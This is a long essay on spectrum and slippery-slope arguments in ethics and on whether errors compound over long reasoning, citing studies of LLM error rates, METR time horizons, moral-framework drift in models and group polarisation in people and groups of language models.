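It may be simpler to say that some of the steps are not improvements. On one theory, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a critical level, which is higher than zero. Suppose the critical level is 10, and the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by how far their welfare exceeds 10. The first 20 steps are then improvements, but the 21st, which lowers welfare from 12.2 to 10.9, makes things worse, and so does every later step.

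Huemer objects that some lives worth living would count against the world because they fall below the critical level. With the level at 10, a world of 16 million people at a welfare of 3 would be worse than a world of one million people in torment at −100, which looks less believable than the Repugnant Conclusion. There is also no obvious reason to choose 10, and the choice determines which step is the first bad one. It would be the 22nd with the level at 9 and the 20th with the level at 11.

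A critic might answer that there is no exact critical level. Two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose every critical level from 3 to 10 is reasonable, and one population is better than another only if it is better at all of those levels. Then the first 20 steps are improvements, the next 12 lead to populations that are incommensurable with the ones before, and the last 12 make things worse. Transitivity still holds, and the argument fails at the 21st step.

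Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that such responses can save transitivity, but they think it is a significant drawback that the incommensurability has to be radical. In the example, suppose one population has a billion people at a welfare of 11 and another has more people at 9.9. On a critical level of 10, lives at 9.9 make the world worse, so no number of them could make the second population better on every reasonable critical level. Adding people then can't make up for a 10% loss of welfare, although it could easily do so a few steps earlier.

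Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), developing Parfit's own response, suggest that some of the populations in such a sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and that "almost better" is not transitive. For example, suppose there are 44 reasonable ways of weighing populations. Each draws a line at a different step, and on each of them, no number of lives below the line can outweigh the lives above it. Any given step is an improvement according to 43 of the 44 ways, or about 98 per cent, yet all 44 rank the last population below the first. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were improvements would be about 36 per cent, but here it is zero.

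This explains how each step can look good while the conclusion looks bad. It helps less with Huemer's two-step argument. At every critical level from 3 to 10, the move from A to A+ makes the world worse, even though it benefits everyone in A and gives 99 million others a life worth living. People who use this response to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have to accept this result instead.

### The sorites paradox

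Philosophers have long studied a related puzzle about vague words, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain can't turn a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) give a moral example in *The Slippery Slope Argument*. If a foetus is sentient at birth, and one second can't make the difference between being sentient and not, then we can go back a second at a time and conclude that it was already sentient at conception.

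A pregnancy lasts about 23 million seconds. Anyone who is sure that there is no sentience at conception must think the argument goes wrong somewhere. If they assume a sharp boundary but have no idea where it is, the chance that it falls in any given second is about 1 in 23 million. Each step therefore deserves far more confidence than the steps of the population argument, but the argument still doesn't support its conclusion.

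The two kinds of argument differ in form, because each step of a sorites makes a change that seems too small to matter, whereas each step of the population argument doubles the number of people and is supposed to be a definite improvement. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, accepts this difference but argues that at least some spectrum arguments still arise from vagueness, and that this may often be the most natural diagnosis. The diagnosis fits the population argument fairly well. For people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion, "better than the first world" is true of the second world and false of the last, with no obvious point where it stops being true.

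### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument also passes through a series of cases, but people use it to argue against taking the first step. In the logical version, the reasons for accepting one practice would commit us to accepting a worse one. In the causal version, accepting the first practice would make people more likely to adopt the worse one later, whether or not they had good reasons. The claim "if voluntary euthanasia is right, killing patients without their consent is right" is a logical slope, which one can answer by pointing to consent. "If we legalise voluntary euthanasia, doctors will end up killing patients without their consent" is a causal prediction, so answering it requires evidence about doctors, courts and hospitals.

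LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, takes causal slippery slopes seriously because our actions affect our institutions and our character, which makes some futures more likely than others. These changes can be for better or worse. He concludes that we can't avoid slippery slopes and should learn to navigate them.

Multiplying probabilities suits causal slopes much better than spectrum arguments. If a feared outcome needs five developments, each with a 0.7 chance given the earlier ones, its overall probability is about 0.17, and every further development it needs lowers the figure. Length is therefore a fair reason to doubt a causal slope, but not always a reason to ignore one, because a small chance of a disaster can outweigh a modest benefit.

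In their first experiment, Corner and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to both considerations. They asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, four slippery slope arguments on subjects including euthanasia and identity cards. The students found an argument more convincing when the researchers described a plausible route to the feared outcome, and also when the outcome was worse. It is sensible to respond to both, though the experiment can't show that the students estimated the risk accurately.

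The same researchers then looked for a reason why slopes might really be slippery. They told another 60 students about an imaginary dispute in Finland over which areas should be protected because they have unusually many large animal species. An area with 149 species had failed to qualify and one with 224 had qualified. Some of the students decided whether an area with 179 species should qualify too. When they also read that an area with 194 species had qualified, 11 out of 15 said yes. When that area had 218 species, none of 15 did. The other students read a slippery slope argument that protecting an area with either 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. They found the argument more convincing when the number was 194, giving it an average rating of 4, compared with 2.6 for 218.

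The difference arose because an area with 179 species is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Accepting one borderline case therefore made the next easier to accept. Later experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) found that people also judged slippery slope arguments stronger when the two ends of the slope were more similar and they had put similar items in the same category.

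Something similar could happen to someone reading a spectrum argument or facing a dilemma that escalates in stages. After accepting 20 steps, they may find the 21st acceptable because it is so close to the 20th. Judging by earlier decisions is reasonable in the Finnish case, since those decisions are the best available evidence of what the authorities mean by "unusually high". But a reader's acceptance of the 20th step is much weaker evidence about whether the 21st makes the world better.

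A society can also slide down a slippery slope without anyone changing their mind about what is right. Corner and colleagues take an example from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Some voters prefer no identity cards to compulsory ones, but prefer compulsory cards to a costly, half-hearted voluntary scheme. Once a voluntary scheme exists, those voters may support making it compulsory, although they would have voted against compulsory cards at the start.

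In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch uses a slippery slope argument to conclude that we should not use any. Such arguments assume that people are bad at sticking to certain distinctions. Enoch argues that people will therefore also fail to distinguish good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so anyone who starts using the good ones will end up using the bad ones too. His argument is a causal one, so its strength depends on how likely good arguments are to lead to bad ones and how much harm the bad ones would do.

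## Whether errors add up from step to step

The credences in the earlier calculations were guesses, since nobody can look up whether a moral premise is true. In arithmetic and programming, researchers can check the answers, so they can count how often a language model goes wrong and see whether its chance of failure grows with task length as the product rule suggests.

### The constant-error model

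Suppose a task has n steps and each step has the same chance, e, of going wrong. Every factor in the product rule is then 1 − e, which gives:

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

| Chance of error per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
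| 0.1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 223 | 693 |

A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy per step scores only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that short tests understate progress.

The formula assumes that e stays the same whatever happened earlier, that nobody corrects a mistake, and that one bad step ruins the whole task. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made it famous as an argument against language models in his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far. If every token has a 0.001 chance of making the answer wrong beyond correction, an answer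 of 2,000 tokens has only a 14 per cent chance of being correct.

LeCun knew that his argument depended heavily on its assumptions. In a 2024 interview, he called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether trained systems behave that way, especially those with a separate program checking their output. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* objects that a model can write down a wrong intermediate answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of being wrong rises and then falls.

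Even a modest ability to recover from errors makes a large difference. Suppose that at each step, a model on the right track has a 0.01 chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 0.1 chance of recovering. After 100 steps, a model that started on the right track has about a 0.91 chance of being on it, and more steps hardly change that. Without recovery, the chance would be 0.37 and would keep falling with more steps.

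### Errors that lead to more errors

The constant-error model can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task so simple that most AI models almost never fail a single step. They gave each AI model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the AI model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the AI model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

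All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without thinking, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate of about 4.5 per cent per turn would produce that result, but the error rate measured at each turn rose as the task went on.

Models might become less accurate over many turns because the text in front of them grows, or because they imitate their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record contained no wrong answers, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more wrong answers the record contained, the further accuracy fell. In very large models, the length of the record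 had almost no effect, but earlier errors still lowered accuracy. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

Thinking mode removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did about equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the researchers found that deleting the earlier turns also helped models that weren't thinking. Ignoring earlier answers wouldn't work in a moral argument, because its later steps depend on the conclusions of the earlier ones. The experiment also looked at mistakes in earlier answers, not mistakes within a single chain of thought. A mistake near the start of a chain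 stays in the model's context while it writes the rest, and could still mislead it.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence against LeCun's forecast. In its test of how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the chance of a fatal error is the same for every addition, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one such error in 10,000 additions.

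### Longer reasoning and scattered mistakes

A model that makes mistakes may keep giving the same wrong answer, or it may give a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish these with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 5. A model that always answers 8 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that answers 2 half the time and 8 otherwise has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

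They used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and programming, and generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, possibly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To check this, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

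The extra reasoning may not cause the scatter. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model writes more when its reasoning is already confused, and the confusion causes both the length and the scatter. The comparison within questions doesn't show errors accumulating either, because the two halves were about equally accurate.

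Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to a sixteenth but leaves the bias unchanged, so it reduces only scattered mistakes. If a model reasons about wild animals 16 times and overlooks the same duty every time, averaging its answers won't correct the omission. On moral questions, researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary, but they can't measure its bias without first agreeing on the right answer. Hägele and colleagues had this problem with open-ended questions about AI safety, where they could report only that the answers varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer.

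### The half-life of an AI agent

Much of the evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way.

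Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model working on a task has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

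This is the constant-error model with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested when Ord was writing, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The model failed short tasks surprisingly often given how well it did on long ones.

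By February 2026, Ord had given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allows the rate to change during a task. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, then:

P(success) = 0.5 to the power (t/h)ᵏ

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models, which gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. His estimate for people is about 0.37. With k at 0.6, a model has a 35 per cent chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25 per cent at a constant failure rate. If moral reasoning followed the same pattern, assuming an equal risk of error at every step would make long chains look less reliable than they are.

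Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human figure, because that would explain its unusual pair of horizons. But Hamilton estimated that its k was close to those of the other models. Ord says he is puzzled, and suggests there may be too little data to say much about any single model.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A failure rate can appear to fall even if no model becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks in a collection have a constant error rate of 0.01 per step and the other half have a constant rate of 0.2. On the first step, 10.5 per cent of attempts fail. On the eleventh, about 3 per cent of the surviving attempts fail, because most of them are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

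*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like METR's, however precise, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two attempts at the same one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single attempt at a two-hour task. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, provided that one-hour and two-hour tasks contain the same mixture of easy and hard ones. The two-hour task is riskier than the pair of one-hour attempts if the rate rises during a task, and safer if it falls.

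Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the original data, including Claude Opus 4.5, attempts made at different times were evidence against both a constant and a falling rate. This result is much less secure in METR's revised data, where it held for only three of the five leading models with enough suitable attempts, and for none of ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent after accounting for the task's difficulty, which the data can't confirm.

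In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most shifted somewhat. The simple half-life model still doesn't fit the revised data. Zhao's fitted curves imply that nine of the ten leading models have an 80% horizon no more than a quarter as long as their 50% horizon. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could still explain that, even if the failure rate stays constant within each task.

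The time a task takes a person is only a rough substitute for its number of steps. A two-hour task may require one difficult idea or two hundred easy operations. People can solve in seconds some simple spatial puzzles that AI models fail to solve, while a model can finish at once a calculation that would take a person days. If long tasks tend to be harder for a model than their human time would indicate, failures will increase faster than human time even if errors never build on one another. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths to tell this effect apart from errors that do build on one another.

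METR's work also gives a reason to think that models sometimes recover from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in models' time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

All these results come from a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than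 people.

### Changing ethical frameworks between steps

Nobody has a comparable error count for moral reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) counted how often a model changes ethical framework from one step to the next, which might look like a sign of error.

The researchers gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 scenarios from three public collections. The models had to reason in four steps: identify the main moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and combine these into a judgment. The researchers call each four-step sequence a trajectory. For every step, another AI model divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do), contractualism (principles that nobody could reasonably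 reject) and contractarianism (rules that self-interested people would agree to because everyone gains). The framework with the most points counted as dominant.

The dominant framework changed in 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of transitions between steps, depending on the model. Only 16.4 to 17.8 per cent of trajectories kept one framework throughout.

A constant-rate model fits these changes poorly. Llama changed framework in 56.7 per cent of transitions. If each of the three transitions in a trajectory had independently carried that chance of a change, about 8 per cent of Llama's trajectories would have kept one framework throughout, but 17.7 per cent did. Scenarios probably differ in how well they suit a single framework, just as METR's tasks differ in difficulty.

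If changing framework were usually a mistake, trajectories with more changes should agree less often with the answer given in the collection. Overall, trajectories that kept one framework agreed 63.8 per cent of the time, and those that changed at every transition agreed 61.8 per cent of the time. Single-framework trajectories did better by 6.7 percentage points for GPT-5 but worse by 2.2 points for Llama.

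Huang and colleagues then ran an experiment that controlled the choice of framework. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either in four structured steps or in a free-form answer. In each format, the models either could use any framework or had to keep to one.

| Accuracy | Free choice of framework | One fixed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Four structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

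Structured steps helped only when the models could choose their own frameworks. This is evidence against the idea that good moral reasoning must stay within one framework, though the scoring may have widened the gap. In the fixed conditions, each model judged every scenario under all five frameworks and the researchers averaged the results, so frameworks that suited a case badly lowered the score. "Accuracy" also means only agreement with the collections' answers, which can be wrong or disputable.

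The instructions may have caused some of the changes of framework. At the third step, utilitarianism became the dominant framework for all three models in the main study, and the researchers admit that asking for "multiple perspectives" may invite a model to weigh benefits against drawbacks. The scores also came from an AI model, and the leading framework in a step typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small difference in scoring could register as a change of framework.

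Three human annotators divided the points in roughly the same way as the AI scorer. They also judged the changes they saw to be logically justified in 94.4 per cent of 90 judgments. The AI scorer apparently rated the changes much lower, giving trajectories an average of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they justified their changes. Trajectories with no changes automatically received a 1, so the average for the rest must have been close to 0. Nearly every change of framework would count as an error by the AI's scores, but hardly any would by the annotators' judgments.

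The researchers also tested whether trajectories that changed framework were easier to overturn. They chose 40 trajectories from Llama and Qwen, 20 that kept one framework and 20 that changed it, and challenged each with three kinds of persuasion. They counted a flip whenever the model reported changing its judgment, even partially. The trajectories that changed framework flipped in 88.3 per cent of trials, compared with 68.3 per cent for the others.

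Most of the difference came from challenges that redescribed the case in terms of its consequences. These flipped 80 per cent of the drifting trajectories and 40 per cent of the others. Appeals to authority flipped almost all trajectories in both groups. The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the strength of the evidence because it was calculated as if the 120 trials were independent, although each trajectory supplied three of them. The drifting may not have caused the flips, since a scenario in which duties and consequences conflict could plausibly produce both.

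The researchers also altered the internal activity of the same two models to influence how consistently the models kept to a framework. This increased the accuracy advantage of consistent trajectories in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, but in Llama it turned an advantage of 1.3 points into a disadvantage of 0.2. Only the altered models were compressed, so compression could account for some of the difference.

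### The missing error rate

Some arguments require a change of moral framework between steps, so a change is not always an error. Someone assessing the wild-animal argument has to compare suffering with enjoyment for premise 2 and consider rights and duties for premise 6. A model that reasoned as a utilitarian throughout would look consistent but might miss the one consideration that defeats the argument. A change can also be a mistake, for example when a model drops a duty without explanation as soon as that duty becomes inconvenient.

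Applying the constant-error model to moral reasoning requires a value for e. In the running-total test, e can be measured because every turn has one correct answer. Collections of moral scenarios usually supply an answer only for the final verdict, and experts who grade the steps may disagree about the premises that matter most. For example, two people who agree on every fact about wild animals can still disagree about premise 3, that a life with more suffering than enjoyment is better not begun, and each will then count the other's judgment as the error.

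The assumed value of e matters a great deal, even for a fairly short argument. The wild-animal argument has ten steps, counting both premises and inferences. If the error rate is 0.01 per step, the argument has a 90 per cent chance of being free of errors. If the rate is 0.1, the chance is 35 per cent. No experiment has shown which rate is closer to the truth.

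## Whether longer deliberation makes moral judgments more extreme

Researchers can test whether more thought makes moral judgments more extreme by asking for a judgment, allowing more time, discussion or text, and asking again. They don't need to know the right answers to do this. The result depends on which kind of extremity they measure. Suppose someone rates pushing the man off the footbridge at 2, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and after some thought moves to 4. The new rating is less extreme because it is at the midpoint of the scale, but it is further from common morality, since most people think pushing him is wrong. Research on attitudes mostly measures how close ratings are to the end of a scale, while research on moral dilemmas mostly measures willingness to sacrifice one person for several.

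### Thinking alone

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser studied whether merely thinking about something, without learning anything new, strengthens people's feelings about it. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students rate fictitious people, each described by four or eight adjectives, from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). For each student, they then picked four people the student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student spent 90 seconds either thinking about one of these people or answering general-knowledge questions, then rated that person again, and repeated this for the other three.

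Ratings became more extreme in 52 per cent of cases after thought and 39 per cent after distraction. The whole difference came from the short descriptions, which had four adjectives. For these, thinking made ratings more extreme by an average of about half a point, while distraction made them less extreme by a third of a point. For descriptions with eight adjectives, ratings became slightly less extreme in both conditions.

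Tesser and Cowan think people add beliefs that fit their first impression, and that a short description leaves more room to do so. That would be a small-scale example of how people's initial leaning can affect which steps they include in an argument. But when the students listed their thoughts about each person, those who had been thinking listed no more that fitted their first impression than those who had been distracted. Tesser and Cowan suspect the lists were a poor measure, because students had unlimited time to write them.

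More time to think usually makes attitudes more extreme, but only up to a point. *Pro-attitudinal advocacy, depolarization, and communicative intentions* (Abeywickrama, 2020) reviews an experiment in which cutting the thinking time from three minutes to 30 seconds raised the probability of a move towards the middle by 27 per cent. In later studies, attitudes were more polarised after three minutes than after either one or five. Given longer, people may run out of thoughts that support their view and lose confidence in the ones they have. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) proposes that the effect of time depends on both how many thoughts people have and what they think of those thoughts.

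The kind of thinking matters too. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) found that merely thinking about alcohol or food polarised attitudes to it slightly, while analysing reasons made them slightly less polarised.

Views with a moral basis may be harder to moderate. Crawford (2021) describes an experiment by Fernbach and colleagues in which people's political positions became less extreme after they explained how a policy would work, but not after they gave reasons for their position. Some later attempts to replicate the moderating effect failed. Sloman (2022) found the effect only on issues that people judge by their consequences, not on issues that involve protected values, which people are unwilling to trade against other goods. If that is right, working through the details of premise 5 of the wild-animal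 argument, on the side effects of destroying habitat, might moderate someone's view of it. Doing the same for premise 6, on rights and duties, would have less effect.

Even when opinions move away from the middle of the scale, they seldom reach either end. A well-known 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show that people who examine mixed evidence become more polarised. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* points out that "polarised" covers two different changes, from a moderate position to a more extreme one and from no position to a moderate one. The first is infrequent. The second is merely forming an opinion, as when someone who had never thought about wild animals comes to lean slightly towards protecting their habitat.

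### Talking with other people

People often think discussion is more likely than solitary thought to produce extreme views. In the classic experiments, people made a choice in private, such as whether a chess player should risk a bold move, then discussed it until the group agreed, and then chose again in private. Groups that leaned towards risk usually became bolder. On subjects where society favours caution, such as marriage, they became more cautious. In this effect, which psychologists call group polarisation, the average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned.

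One explanation is that members hear new arguments, most of which support the side the group already favours. Suppose a group knows seven arguments for a practice and three against, but each member has thought of only two or three of the ten. After an hour of discussion, everyone has heard more arguments for the practice than against it. The other explanation is that members compare themselves with one another and adjust their opinions to what the group seems to approve of. According to Abeywickrama, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, though psychologists tend to prefer the first.

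In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested how deliberation affects judgments on political questions with a strong moral element. Sixty-three citizens of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Their ratings became more extreme, but whether their verdicts moved away from common morality depends on whose morality counts as common, since each city's verdict was already unpopular in the other.

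The composition of the group can reverse the effect. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which each group began with similar numbers on each side of an issue. The two sides moved much closer together. The groups' averages still shifted in the usual way, but this shift was small compared with the convergence. Highly moralised views, such as those on capital punishment, also converged, though Abeywickrama reports that they converged less than lukewarm views did.

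Well-organised discussions also seem to avoid polarisation. In a Deliberative Poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material and discusses it in small moderated groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 of these polls and found that groups did not routinely polarise and tended slightly towards moderation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped publicise group polarisation, accepts that Fishkin's groups are an exception. Sunstein (2000) attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive material with competing claims on each issue.

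Discussion also gives each person more time to think about the subject and more chances to return to it. Brauer (1995) cites research in which repeated exposure to something polarised people's attitudes to it, even without new information. Thinking for longer could therefore cause some of the polarisation that seems to come from group discussion.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

Joshua Greene, whose brain scans Singer cited in his argument about the footbridge, has a dual-process theory which predicts that deliberation changes the verdicts themselves. It holds that quick, automatic responses tend to produce deontological judgments, while slower, conscious thinking tends to produce consequentialist ones. Time to reflect should therefore make people more willing to push the man, and a distracting task should make them less willing. If the theory is right, this utilitarian shift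 would lead people away from common morality in cases like the footbridge, but not in the version where one diverts the trolley, because most people already accept the sacrifice there.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes one of Greene's experiments, in which people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task made them slower to reach utilitarian judgments, as the theory predicts, but it did not change the judgments themselves.

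Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, reported that participants who took the Cognitive Reflection Test before reading moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those who took it afterwards. The test is a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first.

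Their second experiment concerned sex between adult siblings. A strong argument in its defence persuaded people more than a weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. The extra time let the quality of the argument affect their judgment, as someone who favours following good arguments would hope, but did not produce an unpopular verdict by itself.

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, asked people to answer moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save more people. Each person answered twice, first quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, and then after thinking for as long as they liked. In more than 70 per cent of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, meaning it favoured the sacrifice, the first answer was too, so most of these people hadn't reasoned their way to it. A weakness of the design is that people may repeat their first answer to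 look consistent.

The broadest evidence is Rehren's (2024) *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. It covers the usual ways psychologists try to encourage or hinder reflection, including instructions to think carefully, time limits, memory tasks, and stress or tiredness. It includes work from both of the papers just described. The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. If half of people would otherwise accept a sacrifice, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 52 per cent.

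Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies that contradicted Greene's theory seem to have been less likely to be published. One correction for the missing studies lowers the effect to −0.02 and another to −0.11, although Rehren warns that the second method tends to overcorrect. Greene has recommended testing his theory on cases like the footbridge, which involve direct bodily harm. In studies that used only such cases, the effect was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

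Some subsets of the studies support Greene's theory. In studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, for example by checking that people under time pressure answered faster, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. It was 0.15 among students and 0.15 among Europeans, though Rehren knows of no version of Greene's theory that predicts such differences between samples. Results also varied widely, so an average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) lists studies in which time pressure reduced utilitarian judgments, increased them or made no difference, and others in which its effect depended on details such as whether the sacrifice would save five people or 500. The paper itself found that thinking about reasons makes people more responsive to moral norms, which would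 make them less willing to push the man.

Large single experiments have also found little effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 after a delay. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who waited. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction.

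These results count against the idea that reflection by itself makes people utilitarian. But they provide little evidence about very long arguments, because each dilemma presents the case for the sacrifice in a sentence or two, and no participant had weeks to build on it.

### Groups of language models

The clearest evidence of a utilitarian shift in language models comes from Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025). They tested GPT-4.1 and five downloadable models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, and the reasoning models Qwen3 and QwQ.

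In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a detailed argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus. In each round, each copy gave an argument and a rating, and could see what the others had written. Each copy then gave a final rating in private. The researchers ran every trial three times.

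Groups of models rated harmful but beneficial acts as more acceptable than single models did. Across all dilemmas, the shift was 0.31 in log-odds, which would raise the share of ratings above a given point on the scale from 50 to about 58 per cent. The shift came from personal dilemmas, which involve direct harm, such as pushing someone. For these it was 0.59, which would raise the share from 50 to about 64 per cent. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. Groups of three shifted no more than pairs.

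| Model | Shift from solo to group (log-odds) | Group ratings above a point that half of solo ratings exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 69% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 64% |

A higher rating is more utilitarian but not always more extreme. The paper prints a discussion of a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The two copies take turns, giving ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the discussion ends closer to the midpoint than it began. Human group polarisation would have moved a shared starting point of 2 or 3 towards 1, so something else moved these models.

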